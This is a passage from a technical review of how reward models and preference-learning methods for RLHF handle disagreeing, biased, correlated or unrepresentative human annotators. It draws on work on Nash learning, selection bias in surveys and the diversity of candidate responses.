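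Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Reward models trained with this loss agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For policies trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, the researchers redrew the three types' labels for each pair until all three agreed, so no pairs were lost. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of discarding pairs on which the types disagree.

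They recommend avoiding the conflict by training a reward model for each type and averaging the models' rewards. The developer can relabel the comparisons with this average and then run DPO. This method uses every label and is consistent if there is enough data to learn each type's rewards.

### Learning a model of each annotator

Developers rarely know the types, but they can try to infer them if they know which labels came from the same person. A common approach alternates between assigning each person to the type whose reward model best predicts their choices and refitting each type's model. Aouad and colleagues included such a method in their simulation. Fitting two types worked better than standard fitting, but fitting three or five worked less well than fitting two, possibly because each type then had fewer labels. The sign estimator, which doesn't use annotators' identities, did better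 than all of these.

Pairwise labels may not be enough to find the annotator types. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that these labels cannot in general identify how preferences are distributed among annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The earlier result for exactly two groups avoids this problem by fixing the number of groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue for three-way preferences in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

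Chidambaram and colleagues then build a single policy by minimising the largest regret among the groups, rather than by averaging utilities. Regret is how much a group loses compared with its own best outcome. In the 70/30 example, the smaller group would lose 3 units if the policy always chose A, and the larger group would lose 1 unit if it always chose B. Choosing A a quarter of the time limits both losses to 0.75 units, and this split does not depend on the groups' sizes.

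A developer can also give every annotator personal parameters. Fitting a full utility vector for each person usually takes too many labels, but the vectors may have a lot in common. For example, each person's vector might be a mixture of a few shared vectors, so that only the mixing weights are personal. *PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses similar shared structure to reduce the number of labels that personalised reward models need. Adding annotators improves the estimates of the shared part, but each person's weights still have to be estimated from that person's own labels.

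Personal parameters resemble SCAFFOLD's control variates, since both record how one annotator differs from the pool, but personal parameters measure this in utility and control variates measure it in choice rates. Consider a model that gives each annotator a utility difference of m + δ_c, where m is shared and the personal parameters δ_c average to zero. With enough labels from each annotator, m becomes the average utility difference. A control variate is the pool's rate of choosing A minus the annotator's own rate. Control variates also average to zero, but they are centered on the pooled optimum. The values for the 70/30 pool are as follows.

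| Stored for each person | Larger group | Smaller group | Shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal parameter (in units of utility) | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.20 |
| Control variate (in choice probability) | −0.205 | +0.479 | +0.104 |

SCAFFOLD cancels individual differences during training, so the final model does not record them. A personal parameter, by contrast, stays in the model, and a developer can use it afterwards to average utilities, give one group more weight, or serve each person separately. In this simple case SCAFFOLD's control variates contain the same information, although SCAFFOLD doesn't use them this way. Subtracting −0.205 from 0.526 gives 0.731, the larger group's choice rate, which has log-odds of 1.

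With few labels per person, the estimated personal parameters depend heavily on the distribution the developer assumes for them. Developers commonly assume a normal distribution, which is symmetric. If each annotator in the 70/30 pool gave one label, a model with this assumption would favour A, as the sign estimator does.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward model. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the better response. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average.

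Gölz and colleagues explain that if the policy may move any distance from the starting model, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other in direct comparisons, the rule chooses it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule chooses among them at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would be preferred more than half the time. In the earlier example with three colours, blue beats both of the others, so maximal lotteries chooses it whether or not green is an option.

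Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, the distortion of Nash learning equals the earlier lower bound for every method, so no method has a better worst case. The distortion is still above 1. With β = 5, for example, it is 2.53, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

The proof is short. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Although σ is curved, Gölz and colleagues show that a person's chance of preferring A to B, minus one half, is never more than

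β · (u(A)/4 − ℓ·u(B)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

This bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for averages over people and responses. If U is the average utility of the Nash policy and U* that of the best policy, then U/4 − ℓU* is at least 0, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. The proof for the Borda count uses the linear bounds twice, which gives a weaker guarantee.

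The result for Nash learning holds for any starting model, any limit on how far the policy may move from it, and any comparison set that includes every pair. RLHF has no such guarantee. In an earlier example, the starting model almost never produced response C, but comparisons with C led RLHF to favour B over A. Nash learning compares the responses that the policy can produce, which are mostly A and B. Since people prefer A to B 71% of the time, it chooses A and avoids the large loss.

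*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes another rule for combining preferences, which gives groups influence in proportion to their size and can be adjusted gradually towards choosing the response that beats all others.

Adding annotators reduces the sampling error in Nash learning roughly as one over the square root of their number, but it does not reduce the distortion. In the 70/30 example, A wins 52.6% of its comparisons with B, so Nash learning always chooses A. When each annotator gives several labels, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies only to methods that give a response at most an equal share of the probability if it loses to every other response in direct comparisons. B loses to A in the example but has the higher average utility. A method that reliably maximises average utility must therefore sometimes choose a response that most annotators reject, and anonymous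 single labels are not enough to identify those cases.

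## Errors that the whole annotator pool shares

A method that recovers the exact average utility of an annotator pool can still be wrong about people outside it. If the annotators all misread an instruction, or all come from one narrow group, their labels share an error that averaging cannot remove. This error is b in the earlier formula for mean squared error, b² + s²/N + v/(nN).

### Correlated errors

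Suppose each of N annotators makes an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ. (In this section σ² is a variance rather than the logistic function, and ρ is no longer the average drift.) The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

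As N grows, this falls towards σ²ρ instead of zero. The table shows the case σ² = 1.

| Annotators | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.1 | Typical error if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

With this correlation, 1,000 annotators are about as accurate as ten independent ones, and a million would do hardly any better.

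The annotators' disagreements do not reveal this, because they reflect only the part of the error that the annotators do not share. A developer who estimated the standard error from the scatter among 1,000 annotators would get 0.03, about a tenth of the true figure.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who work in separate groups, such as teams at different contractors. If errors have correlation ρ within each group of m people and are uncorrelated between groups, N annotators are equivalent to N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 annotators in five groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, while 1,000 in twenty groups of 50 are equivalent to about 169. Finding new sources of annotators therefore helps more than hiring more people from the same source. This value of ρ is only an illustration,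 since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

The formula also assumes that the errors average to zero across groups. If every group errs in the same direction, adding groups does not remove the shared error.

### Who joins the pool

Suppose the 70/30 example describes the whole population, so average utility favours B by 0.20. Suppose also that people in the larger group, who prefer A, are twice as likely to sign up as annotators. The smaller group then makes up only 18% of the pool, and the pool's average utility favours A by 0.29. A method that measured this average perfectly would choose A, although B is better for the population on average. Recruiting ten times as many people through the same channel would give the same mixture.

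A developer who knew about the imbalance could correct it by counting each label from the smaller group twice. But if nobody from a group signs up, the developer has no labels from that group to reweight.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for errors of this kind. Let f be the fraction of a population that responds to a survey, and s the standard deviation of everyone's answers, including the answers that non-respondents would have given. Let q be the correlation across the population between a person's answer and whether that person responds. Then

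sample average − population average = q × √((1 − f)/f) × s.

If a survey picks people at random and they all respond, q is close to zero. When the population is large, even a small departure from zero makes the estimate much less accurate. Using a survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that q was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With that value, a sample of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be off by about 2.5 percentage points and have the same mean squared error as a random sample of about 400 people. In the 70/30 example, if 1% of the population signed up, the error of 0.49 would correspond to a q of only 0.027.

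Nobody can estimate q from the sample alone, because the sample leaves out everyone who didn't respond. Meng could estimate it because the election result gave the true vote shares, but developers of reward models have no official count of preferences to compare with their sample.

The problem recurred in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that the survey's errors for Trump were within the usual margin in states with small samples, such as Vermont, but exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, including California and Texas.

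Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination provide another test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received at least one dose.

| Survey | Average number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
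|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 per week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, was the most accurate. It recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to members without home internet access. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points after weighting. In April 2021, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Household Pulse weighted its responses by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points, so adjusting for those characteristics was not enough.

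*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, accepts that size does not guarantee accuracy but argues that the survey's purpose was to detect local trends quickly. A constant error would cancel out in comparisons between weeks. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so it distorted the trend as well.

### Crowd workers and experts

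*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison. In 2,885 cases, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the crowd workers' label still differed from the experts' in 23.6% of these cases. The two pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 cases, and in the remaining mismatches one pool called the comparison a tie.

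These figures include more than the difference between the pools, because two pairs of people from a single pool would also disagree sometimes. If there are no ties and everyone has an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, two pairs that each agree internally will still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Individual variation in MultiPref is large, as the two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of all comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, attributed most disagreements in MultiPref and a similar dataset to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts rather than to annotators' mistakes.

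More annotators would average out this individual variation, but not a systematic difference between crowd workers and experts. The six models' win rates are a better guide to that difference. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so independent random variation in the labels would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points. Six models are a small sample, but the two pools probably differ systematically, though only slightly on average.

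Both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching pools would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. Jha also suspects that reward models inherit the disagreements on individual comparisons, but did not test this. Disagreements that vary at random between comparisons should partly cancel during training, but a consistent difference in taste, such as one pool's preference for longer answers, would not.

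### Annotators who contradict themselves

If people's answers vary at random around a stable view, collecting more labels reduces the error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers can also be biased in one direction. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and an equivalent request 0.

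The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. Recruiting more people with the same mix of habits would not have produced this change. Screening applicants by background would not help much either, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

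The result shows that the majority verdict depends on how a developer treats inconsistent annotators. It doesn't show that removing them made the verdicts more accurate, since the consistent annotators may simply have been stricter. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Even removing annotators at random would reverse some close votes. The annotators also rated how harmful prompts were rather than choosing between responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

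Consistency checks also miss some errors. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If the instructions lead everyone to the same wrong reading, the annotators will be consistent and agree with one another, but their labels will measure the wrong quality.

### Annotators under strain

Working conditions could create a shared error even among people with different values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction g of the labels come from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a particular response by δ, the pool's rate of choosing that response rises by gδ.

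They illustrate this with g = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, which turns an even split into 53% to 47%. The fitted reward difference is then 0.12 instead of zero. Reinforcement learning could magnify this. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used in an earlier example, a policy that initially produced both responses equally often would end up producing the favoured one 77% of the time. This calculation does not depend on the number of annotators or the correlation between their errors.

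The paper proposes an audit and does not estimate how common the effect is. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices drift during a work session or after exposure to distressing prompts. Drift would support the hypothesis if changes in the prompts, models or instructions did not explain it.

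### Candidate responses that are too similar

Annotators can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses they see. In a linear reward model, a comparison provides no information about the weight on a feature if both responses have the same value for it. A religious person and a secular person might want different replies to a message about bereavement, but if every candidate reply is secular, their choices cannot reveal this, no matter how many annotators are added.

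Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and responses written to express different values. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

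Drawing several responses from one model did little to widen the choice. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. The researchers then told a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

They also tested whether training could teach models these values. Using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, they had GPT-4o choose whichever response better expressed a given value, and trained models on its choices. With independently sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated responses, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons.

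Each training set expressed a single value, so conflicts between annotators cannot explain the failures. The experiment shows that the response set limits what a model can learn, so the choice of responses can hide a preference completely, as well as change the Borda ranking of the responses that annotators see. The experiment does not measure how well training on human labels would work, because the same GPT-4o judge chose the training labels and scored the results.

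### Pool sizes and experiments with more labels

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build a new dataset, Community Alignment. They compare it with HH-RLHF and PRISM.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | About 1,470 (mean) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) |

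If these pools were random samples from the 70/30 population, and each person's utility were known exactly, the standard errors of the average utility difference would be 0.17, 0.05 and 0.03. All three are smaller than the 0.49 error that arose when one group was twice as likely to sign up. Correcting that imbalance would therefore help much more than increasing the pool from 115 annotators to 3,603.

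The larger datasets also had more carefully chosen annotators. PRISM has a subset of 473 people in the United States and Britain balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and Community Alignment has a balanced subset of 2,215 people across its five countries. HH-RLHF has none. Imai and colleagues found that the strength of preferences varied least in HH-RLHF. This could reflect its small pool, but the dataset also covers a narrower range of values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pool size.

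If N annotators each give n labels, for a fixed total of T, the earlier error formula becomes b² + s²/N + v/T. The error is smallest when each label comes from a different person, but methods that fit each annotator separately need many labels per person.

Experiments on other kinds of labels also show diminishing returns from labelling the same item repeatedly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading the labels across many items worked better than concentrating them on a few. In one collection, the first additional label on an item reduced prediction loss by 0.583, and the second by 0.221.

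The best number of labels per item depends on what a developer wants to learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and trained models on the labels of between 3 and 100 people per pair. With about ten labels per pair, a model matched the overall distribution of labels nearly as well as with 100, but it needed between 20 and 50 to learn which pairs people disagreed about. Since all the labels came from the same pool, the experiment measures how quickly a model approaches the pool's answer, not whether that answer represents anyone else.

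*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) varied the quantity and quality of preference comparisons, not the number of annotators. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated ones improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 human annotators took part in the curation, so the improvement did not require a large pool. But better benchmark scores do not show that so few people represent the model's users.

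None of these three experiments varied the number of people who supplied preference labels. Community Alignment could support such a test, because at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. A developer could train one reward model on labels from a few hundred people in four of the countries, then add labels from either more people in those countries or the same number of people in the fifth. If only the second addition improved the model's predictions for other people in the fifth country, the original error would have come from the pool's composition rather than its size.
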